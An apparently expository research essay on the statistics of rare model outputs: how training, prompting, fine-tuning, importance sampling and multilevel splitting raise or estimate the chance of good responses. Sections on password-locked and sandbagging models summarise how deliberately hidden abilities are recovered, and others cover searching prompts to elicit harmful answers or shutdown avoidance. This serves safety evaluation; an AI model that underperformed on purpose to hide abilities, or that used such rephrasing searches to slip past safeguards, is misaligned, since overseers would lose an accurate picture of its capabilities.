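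Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30% to 46%. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. The gap between trained and untrained models narrowed substantially as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training had mostly turned known but unlikely answers into the most likely ones.

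The most useful evidence in this dispute comes from questions that models answered incorrectly in all 128 samples before training. After training, the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly when they always chose the most likely token. Some of these answers may be guesses, but the training had not supplied the facts, so 128 failures were poor evidence that a model lacked the knowledge.

Such questions made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and GRPO reinforced them. However, training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the models scored about 4% to 5% before training.

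### What finite sampling can settle

Suppose training raises p, the probability of solving a given problem in one attempt, from one in a million to one in ten. With 1,024 attempts, the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, and the trained model is virtually certain to solve it. The result would look the same if the base model's p had been exactly zero. Only a success from the base model could distinguish the two cases, and it would take about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

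Without top-p sampling, the base model gives every response some probability, so in the literal sense reinforcement learning cannot extend what the model can reach. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on values of k that are practical for a developer. Both their study and that of Cheng, Huang and colleagues used top-p, but a solution that it excludes may become available again when the setting changes.

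Claims about whether reinforcement learning extends what the base model can reach are therefore defensible only for a given number of attempts. Yue and colleagues can say that on familiar mathematics and programming, a base model given around a thousand attempts solves nearly everything its trained version solves, and sometimes more, but they go too far in treating the base model as an upper bound. The Gemma model's 749 successes on a BoxNet question are one counterexample at that number of attempts. Another is the puzzle family that Sun and colleagues' model mastered after failing every attempt at first.

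Researchers who think reinforcement learning extends what the base model can reach can argue that training sometimes makes problems easy that the base model fails a thousand times or more, including kinds of problems absent from the training data. This does not show on its own that the model has learned a new strategy, because making an old strategy much more likely could produce the same result. Whether a reliable procedure built from familiar steps counts as new is partly a matter of definition.

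For a developer, the number of attempts needed to find a solution matters more than whether training counts as extending the base model's reach. On the BoxNet question, the trained model needs one or two attempts on average, while the base model's 1,024 failures suggest that it needs at least 340. On the CodeContests question, the positions are reversed, with about three attempts for the base model and at least 340 for the trained one. A developer with a verifier can alternate between the two models, which takes at most about twice as many attempts as always knowing which one to use.

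## Raising the base probability with prompts, examples and fine-tuning

Changing the prompt to raise the base probability p often takes much less compute than training the model or drawing more responses. p depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a model that gives a good response once in a million draws under one wording may give one in a hundred under another. The better prompt cuts the number of draws needed by a factor of about 10,000. A long run of failures under the worse prompt puts an upper bound on p only for that wording.

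The probability of unwanted behaviour also depends on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. The estimates varied substantially with both the distribution of prompts and the model.

### Assistant-like answers from pre-trained models

A model with only pre-training makes a poor assistant. It may repeat a question or add new ones instead of answering. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how much further training changes this. The researchers had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the pre-trained version the same query and preceding text, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

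The fine-tuned model's chosen token was also the pre-trained model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and was among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models differed most near the start of a response.

We can infer little about p from these percentages. In a 200-token response, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens. If the pre-trained model gave each of them a probability of one in 100, it would produce all 16 with probability 10⁻³², although many other wordings might be just as good. The test also gave the pre-trained model the chat model's preceding text at every position, so it measured how the model continues a good opening, not how often it produces one. A prompt can supply that opening. Lin and colleagues found that the words "Thank you for asking! The" were enough to get a fluent answer.

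The URIAL method places a set of rules and three example questions with polished answers before the user's query, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On a test set made by the researchers who developed it, URIAL matched or beat the official trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

Later tests of URIAL were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more models with MT-Bench, a set of questions and follow-ups whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

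| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, trained version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the trained versions only on first answers from Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Its weak answers to follow-up questions are partly due to its examples, which all show a single question and answer. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more examples also helped if they were of high quality, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and scores remained below those of the trained versions.

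Part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. At temperature zero, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. A bad prompt can lower the score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with the three correct ones, but 3.73 when the researchers paired the example questions with answers to different kinds of question.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, makes a similar comparison for reasoning, between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 problems, the base and trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for a more restrictive one. Replacing a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's responses with the trained model's choices recovered the gains from training, and a similarly small number of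 replacements in the other direction removed them. At the positions that changed most, training had mainly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible. Fine-tuning on given answers changed many more positions.

The swaps need the trained model to supply the tokens, so they show where training has its effect but don't replace it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that steering a pre-trained model's internal activity recovers much of a reasoning model's advantage, but this method has the same limitation because researchers use the reasoning model to help determine how to steer. The share recovered differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

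Safe behaviour may take a more superficial change to a model than correct reasoning does. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes were sufficient for safety and for removing toxic language, but they left a gap on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA gap suggests that truthfulness takes more than a change of style. However, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to look only at the output layer. On school mathematics, they got higher accuracy from other methods that added no more information to the model.

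### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

When fine-tuning improves a model, it is usually unclear whether the training revealed an ability or taught one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not, so adding a short string to the same question changed p without changing the weights. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

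A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, repeated training on a single demonstration was often enough. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, often left performance well below the hidden level, however many the researchers used. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in other areas, but training on a kind of task that the researchers had never locked recovered little.

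Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that only checked whether each answer was correct. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability when the weak model being imitated was good enough. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because good solutions rarely appeared. It failed when the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, because there were no good answers to reinforce.

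The weights contained the hidden ability in all of these cases, but the chance of sampling it varied. If the probability p of a good answer is one in a million, 50 rounds of 640 answers have only a 3% chance of containing one. With a demonstration, the model doesn't have to sample a good answer first, because someone else has already written one.

Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well, either before hiding the ability or at the same time, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a small-scale test, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

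*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) repeated the test on two larger models with hidden abilities, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both models. Demonstrations of other tasks helped the model that underperformed on many tasks but did almost nothing for the one that underperformed selectively. The same fine-tuning sometimes improved models with no hidden abilities, by ten percentage points in one case, so an improvement is weak evidence that a model had a hidden ability.

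Some methods need no good demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that writing the first words of the response for the model partly restored a locked ability without any training, as one might expect if the opening largely determines what follows. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned locked models on a weak model's annotated work, then applied reinforcement learning with the weak model as the judge. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance, but only from models not built to resist such methods.

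### The best prompt among many

If p varies between prompts, a developer may want to know how high it would get if they searched more prompts. Jones and colleagues answer this for unwanted behaviours, such as giving harmful instructions or choosing to avoid a shutdown. They call the probability that one response to a query shows the behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. This is the same measure as p, but for an unwanted behaviour instead of a good response, so their method could also be used to search for good behaviour.

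Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the share S of queries above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the probability gives

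−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s), where s = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Suppose the fitted line gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁵. The magnitude of log₁₀ Q has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and each further tenfold increase in n shrinks it by another sixth.

| Queries | Forecast for the best query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
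| 1 million | 1 in 780 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 47 |

Across all the evaluation set sizes tested, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 86% of those from 900 queries. About a third of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecast fails if the evaluation set lacks the kind of query that matters most. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic. The behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others. A developer looking for good behaviour could be misled in the same way, because a few hundred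 ordinary prompts may contain nothing like the unusual one that works.

Searching over prompts does not necessarily take fewer draws than sampling one prompt repeatedly, even if the best prompt has a higher p. If a developer draws one response to each of many randomly chosen prompts, each draw succeeds with probability equal to the average p across prompts. The best of M prompts can have at most M times their average p, for the same reason that best-of-N can raise a probability at most N-fold. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has p = 1/100 and the rest have p = 0. The average is one in a million, so the first success takes a million draws on average, the same as with a single prompt whose p is one in a million.

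The search is worthwhile if the prompt also works on other problems, since each further success then takes about 100 draws. It is also worthwhile if the developer can compare prompts before any of them succeeds. Jones and colleagues could usually do so because a single run of the model gives the probability of a text specified in advance, but nobody can compute that probability for a proof that does not exist yet.

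Another way to guide the search is to learn from failures. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reflects in words on earlier attempts and uses what it learns to rewrite the prompt. Across six tasks, this beat GRPO by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer sampled attempts. Forecasts can also help decide which source of prompts to spend the budget on. Jones and colleagues compared a model that wrote queries with a better one that used 10 to 100 times as much of the budget per query. Their forecasts picked the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

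It doesn't matter to a developer who wants good behaviour if the prompt a search finds is unusual, but it matters in a safety test, because the search can find a failure that no user would ever trigger. Eshra and colleagues point out that this kind of search shows where a model fails but not how probable the failure is under ordinary prompts. Importance sampling can recover that probability if the tester knows how much the search favoured each prompt.

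### What prompts and examples add from outside

A prompt that contains a complete proof of the lemma raises p almost to one, but only because someone has already proved it. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example that asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of whether it knows French, while pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Many useful prompts lie in between. "Try a symmetry argument" may multiply p by a thousand, but someone has to suspect that symmetry will help.

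Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure such outside help in bits. For a given model and level of performance, they define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the model. This length includes any prompt, examples or new weights in compressed form, but not the model or standard software. Since nobody can compute the shortest length, every program they find gives only an upper limit on the task's complexity.

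On GSM8K, the pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The last few points can take far more bits. SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best score only with about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After further training by their developers, both models tested came close to their best scores with about a kilobyte, though that training had included examples from GSM8K.

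Raising p from one in a million to one in a hundred takes about 13 bits. Choosing the best of M prompts supplies at most log₂ M bits, so getting 13 bits this way means trying at least 2¹³, or about 8,000, prompts. A program of a few hundred bytes is easy to store, but there are too many programs of that length for a blind search, so the information has to come from people, data or another model. GSM8K has thousands of worked solutions, and a person can write an example of an honest answer to a praise-seeking user in a minute. An unproved lemma has no demonstration, and people may be able to offer only hints or proofs of related results.

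Failed elicitation is even less conclusive. The best p a developer has found is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a prompt nobody has tried may work better. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same in a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning may tell them apart, because bringing out an existing ability can take very little data, but a successful fine-tune may also have taught the model something new. Jones and colleagues add that a search can miss a behaviour by trying the wrong kinds of prompt. If a developer tries 50 prompts and all 1,000 draws from each one fail, p is probably below 0.3% for any given prompt in that set, but a fifty-first prompt could still work every time.

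## Rare-event simulation: importance sampling and splitting

A developer who cannot find a prompt that makes good responses common can still do better than drawing samples independently. Since the 1950s, statisticians and physicists have studied events too rare to sample directly, mostly with two methods. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and corrects for the difference. Splitting sets intermediate levels on the way to the event, each less rare than the event itself, and copies the samples that reach each level. Researchers have used both methods on language models mainly to measure rare failures, but the same arithmetic applies to rare good responses.

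### Estimating a probability and finding an example

A developer may want to know how small p is, or may just want one good response. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* that users of scientific simulators often need both examples of an extreme event and a reliable estimate of its probability.

Finding a failure does not show how common it is and, less obviously, being able to estimate a failure's probability does not mean you can find an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate at about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random.

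With plain sampling, as noted earlier, estimating p takes far more draws than finding an example. The number of successes in n draws has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of the estimate:

√[(1 − p)/(np)], or about 1/√(np) for small p.

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 successes.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed for an estimate. In the earlier use of the method, the base model supplied the draws and the developer wanted an average under some other target. Here the developer wants a probability under the base model, and the draws come from another distribution, the proposal. Each good response counts in proportion to how much less likely the proposal makes it:

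estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of base(y)/proposal(y) over the good responses drawn.

Suppose p is one in 10,000 for the lemma, and a proposal makes every valid proof exactly 1,000 times as likely. A tenth of its responses are then valid, and each valid proof has a weight of 1/1,000. If 1,000 draws contain 100 valid proofs, the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a relative error of about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million draws for the same relative error.

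The ideal proposal is the base model conditioned on success. Every draw from it is good and has weight p, so a single draw gives p exactly. But computing that weight requires already knowing p, and getting one such draw by rejection sampling takes 1/p base-model draws on average, which is the sampling the developer hoped to avoid.

Real proposals can fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the squared relative error:

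(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the probability that a draw from the proposal is good, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the base model's distribution over good responses and the proposal's. D is zero when the proposal makes every good response more likely by the same factor, as in the example above.

A large D can make importance sampling much worse than plain sampling. Suppose half of the base model's valid proofs use induction and half use contradiction. A proposal produces a valid proof by induction in half of its draws, but a valid proof by contradiction only once in 100 million draws. In 1,000 draws, it will almost certainly produce about 500 valid proofs by induction and none by contradiction. The estimate will then be about half the true value, although its apparent error will be only 3%. If a valid proof by contradiction does appear, its weight is 5,000, and the estimated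 probability jumps to about 5. The estimate's variance is 2,500 times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws.

Dean and Dupuis (2007) warn in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* that such cases are not hard to find, and that the instability may stay hidden until someone has generated a massive amount of data. Inspecting the importance weights helps little, because the sample is missing the responses that would reveal the problem.

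One safeguard is to mix the proposal equally with the base model. The mixture gives every response at least half its base probability, so no weight can exceed two, and the method needs at most about twice as many draws as plain sampling. In the example, though, proofs by contradiction would come almost entirely from the base model's half of the draws, so the estimate would be no more accurate than one from plain sampling.

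### Prompts and altered models as proposals

A changed prompt can serve as a proposal. The developer adds "Try a symmetry argument" to the prompt, draws responses, and weights each valid proof by

P(y | original prompt) / P(y | changed prompt).

Getting both probabilities only takes running the model over the finished text twice. The result estimates p under the original prompt.

However, the weights can vary enormously. If the model tends to begin with "Following the hint", its proofs may have almost no probability under the original prompt and contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The hint may also make valid proofs that do not use symmetry rarer. A developer who only wants a proof can ignore the weights, so importance sampling adds nothing beyond the proposal in that case.

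Slightly rewording a request can greatly change p. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing.

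Angell and colleagues created their proposal distributions by changing the model instead of the prompt. They subtracted the model's average internal activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations as it generated text. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they could also mix in the original model's probabilities at each token or switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens.

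This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to estimate how often models gave harmful answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer. The reference values came from 10,000 draws per query, so they cannot confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is a correct proof of an open problem.

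### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses a proposal from a family of candidates by minimising the KL divergence of the ideal proposal from the candidate. That divergence equals a constant minus

the average of log proposal(y) over the base model's good responses.

The best candidate is therefore the one that gives these responses the highest average log-probability. Beh and colleagues prove that if the divergence is D, the proposal produces a good response with probability at least e^(−D). If D is 2.3, for example, each draw has at least a one in ten chance of being good.

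The developer can estimate the average by drawing responses from an initial proposal and weighting the good ones. Angell and colleagues did this in one step. They generated responses with randomly chosen settings, weighted the harmful ones, and picked the settings that gave those responses the highest weighted average log-probability.

The one-step version fails if the first batch contains no good responses. With a graded score, the developer can instead approach the event in rounds:

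1. Draw a batch from the current proposal and score it.
2. Set a threshold that about the top tenth of the batch reaches.
3. Weight the responses above the threshold by base(y)/proposal(y), and fit the next proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the event, then draw a new batch to estimate p.

Suppose a response consists of 20 two-way choices, all of which must be right. The base model gets each one right half the time, so p is about one in a million. The candidate proposals differ only in how often they make the right choice, and the score is the number of right choices. The table shows the results when each batch is large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

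| Round | Chance that each choice is right | Threshold | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13 right | about 1 in a million |
| 2 | 68% | 16 right | 0.05% |
| 3 | 81% | 18 right | 1.6% |
| 4 | 91% | 20 right | 14% |

Four batches of 1,000 draws would lead to a proposal that often succeeds. The method is fast because the score ranks a response with 13 right choices as closer to success than one with 10.

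### Searching when the event is yes or no

Many events have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. It is easy to check whether the agent deleted the data, but when it didn't, it is hard to tell how close it came. They keep the yes/no check as the definition of the event and use a separate graded signal, called a surrogate, to guide the search. They train a copy of the model to score highly on the surrogate, with a penalty for departing from the original, and use the copy as the proposal.

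The surrogate does not have to match the event exactly. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command, the surrogate can reward the command alone. Some draws will then be wasted because the agent lacks the permissions. Rewarding only one way of gaining permissions would be worse, because the proposal would rarely sample the others and the estimate could be far too low.

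The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, they estimated the probability that a particular token would appear somewhere in the response to a fixed prompt, which let them calculate accurate reference values from next-token probabilities. For probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the typical 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ was a factor of about 16. Such estimates are rough, but plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

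The surrogate in this test was the log-probability of the target token, an unusually good guide. A developer looking for a proof has nothing comparable. The search method matters even with a useful score. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk that repeatedly alters a response and favours changes that improve its score. Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events and found no examples of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

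### Multilevel splitting

Splitting changes where each attempt starts without changing the model's probabilities. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on nuclear shielding. Very few particles get through a thick barrier, but many get part of the way. A simulation can copy the particles that get part of the way and continue the copies from there, instead of starting every particle outside the barrier.

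The version that keeps the number of particles fixed works as follows:

1. Choose a score that measures progress and a series of levels, the last of which is the event itself.
2. Start N particles and run each one until it reaches the first level or fails. Record the share that succeed.
3. Pick N starting points at random, with repetition, from the places where the survivors reached the level. Run a new copy from each until it reaches the next level or fails.
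4. Repeat up to the last level, and multiply the recorded shares together.

The multiplication works because a probability can be broken into a chain of conditional ones:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level before it).

Suppose p is one in a million and breaks into six levels, each passed one time in ten. With 1,000 particles per level, the estimated share that passes each level has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. In the ideal case, where the six estimates are independent, the squared errors add up to about 0.054, for a relative error of about 23%. The procedure takes 6,000 attempts at a level. If each level covers a sixth of a response, that is as much text as 1,000 full responses. Plain sampling would need about 18 million full responses for the same accuracy.

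Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, notes that for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all are equally hard to pass. As the number of levels grows, the squared relative error approaches ln(1/p)/N, which would lower the relative error here from 23% to 12%, but each added level requires another round of attempts. If bad spacing leaves one level with a pass rate of one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 particles passes it, which makes the estimate zero.

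Developers rarely know the pass rates in advance, so adaptive versions of splitting set each level during the run, for instance at the score that the top tenth of the particles reach.

Finding one example can take far fewer samples than estimating p. If a task has six checkpoints and the model passes each one time in ten, a developer can save the first attempt that passes a checkpoint and retry the next stage from there. Each stage takes ten attempts on average, so the whole search takes about 60 stage attempts, while restarting from the beginning each time would take about a million full attempts. Similarly, the 200-step response that took 1.4 billion independent draws, with a 0.9 chance of success at each step, needs about 222 step attempts if a reliable check follows every step.

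Restarting a language model from a checkpoint is easy because the model only needs the text so far. A network simulator, by contrast, has to store everything needed to resume a run, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes. An agent that has already sent emails or changed files is harder to return to an earlier state.

### When splitting fails

These savings depend on a score that tracks progress. Suppose p is one in a million and a proof checker accepts or rejects only complete proofs. A developer could set levels by length, but every response would pass all of them until the last. The product would be

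1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 10⁻⁶,

and finding a proof would still take a million attempts at the last stage. The copies would only add cost.

Splitting can make successes rarer if the score is misleading. Suppose a checkpoint keeps the top-scoring tenth of partial responses and makes ten copies of each. If all the responses that would eventually succeed are in that tenth, the expected number of successes rises tenfold. If only a tenth of them are, the expected number stays the same, and if only 1% are, it falls tenfold. This could happen if the score favours confident algebra but the only working proof starts with an odd-looking detour. The product formula would also underestimate p, because it assumes that every success passes every level.

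The survivors also have to be able to reach the goal. Suppose nine-tenths of the partial proofs that pass a checkpoint contain a subtle error and can never succeed, while the others always pass the next checkpoint. The average pass rate is still one in ten, but a developer who saves only one partial proof has a 90% chance of getting stuck. Saving 100 makes it almost certain that some are sound. The estimate of 60 attempts therefore applies only when every saved partial response has about the same chance of success.

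Finally, the copies have to diverge. A language model usually draws new tokens for each copy, but if it always chooses the most likely token, identical copies will stay identical. Even with random draws, a confident model's copies may repeat the same mistake. In simulations where copying reduces variety too much, Subedi and colleagues add a step that randomly alters each copy while preserving the distribution they want to sample from. They applied their method to a climate model to find weather that was both unusually hot and dry. For events with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, they needed 9 to 1,413 times less computation than plain sampling. Temperature and rainfall gave them a natural score, but few language tasks have one.

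Some versions of splitting make a fixed number of copies of each survivor instead of keeping the population constant. Dean and Dupuis show that a poor score can then make the number of particles grow exponentially. If each survivor gets ten copies but the true pass rate is one in five, the population doubles at every level and is about a million times larger after 20 levels. But they point out that no particle's weight can exceed one, so splitting cannot produce the enormous weights that make importance sampling unreliable with a bad proposal.

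### Rare inputs to language models

Wu and Hilton tested how well different methods estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token on random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs.

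The two importance-sampling methods sampled inputs more often if they raised the model's score for the target token. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find tokens that raised the score in combination, and did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produced the token. They recorded the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined the parts in every possible way. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the real ones did. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests. They remain interested in methods like this one because such methods could work when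 suitable inputs are too hard to find, as with SHA-256.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same tests. They found that the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because those methods had found no input that produced them. In their splitting method, the particles are final-layer activations instead of texts. A particle's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches zero. At each level, the method discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the others, and shifts the copies at random, rejecting any shift that takes a copy back below the level. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the copies from becoming too unrealistic.

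When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting generally did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two were close on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate rare events. A safety tester who is worried about missing a failure might prefer that bias.

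The accuracy of splitting depends on how well the fitted distribution matches real activations, and splitting may reach activations that no text could produce. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs give only about four successes, so the reference value has a relative error of about 48% by the 1/√(np) rule.

Both studies concern rare inputs to a model that always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness is in the input. The base probability p instead concerns random responses to one prompt, as in the experiments of Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Splitting in activation space does not carry over directly to that setting, because its score measures the distance to one known token. To use splitting on a proof, a developer would have to copy partial proofs and judge which ones are likely to lead to a correct proof.

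## Guiding generation with scores for partial responses

The ideal score for a partial proof is the chance that the base model will finish it correctly. A developer who knew this chance for all partial proofs could use the scores alone to write a valid proof on the first try, one token at a time, without copying or discarding any of them.

### Sampling with the exact value function

The value function V assigns each partial response the average final reward it would get if the base model finished it. With a proof checker, V is the probability that the finished proof is valid. V of the empty response is then p, the base model's chance of success.

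Take as the target the base model conditioned on success, which gives each valid proof y the probability base(y)/p. The chance that one of the target's proofs begins with some text x is the sum of these probabilities over all valid proofs that begin with x. Under the base model, those proofs have a total probability of base(x) × V(x), so

target(x) = base(x) × V(x) / p.

Writing the same formula for x followed by a token t, and dividing one by the other, gives

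target(t | x) = base(t | x) × V(x + t) / V(x).

V(x) is the same for every t, so the developer can weight each possible next token by its base probability times the value of the extended text, draw a token in proportion to these weights, and repeat until the response ends. As Rohatgi and colleagues note, this procedure samples exactly from the target distribution. It also works for a tilted distribution with any β, provided V averages exp(reward/β) instead of the reward.

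Suppose a model begins an answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the answers that begin with A turn out well, compared with half of those that begin with B. Guided sampling weights each opening by its probability times its chance of turning out well, which is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B, so it begins with B about 85% of the time. After either opening, it continues only in ways that can still succeed.

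A filter that only blocks immediate mistakes would leave A at 90%, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, give an example where a model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A filter that blocked every rule-breaking token produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The five letters of "mortg" obey the rule, but almost no natural continuation would, so their value is close to zero.

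### Whole-response and per-step coverage

The compute needed for rejection sampling depends on C_max, the worst-case ratio for whole responses, while guided sampling depends on the ratio for each step, V(x + t)/V(x). Multiplying the step ratios along a valid proof cancels every intermediate value and leaves 1/p, which is 10,000 for the lemma. If a proof had 200 steps with equal ratios, each ratio would be only 1.047.

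In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, the ratio was 2 for each step and 2¹⁰⁰ for whole responses. With an exact guide, about 200 single steps would be enough. In general, the computation needed for guided sampling grows roughly in proportion to response length, as long as the per-step ratio does not also grow.

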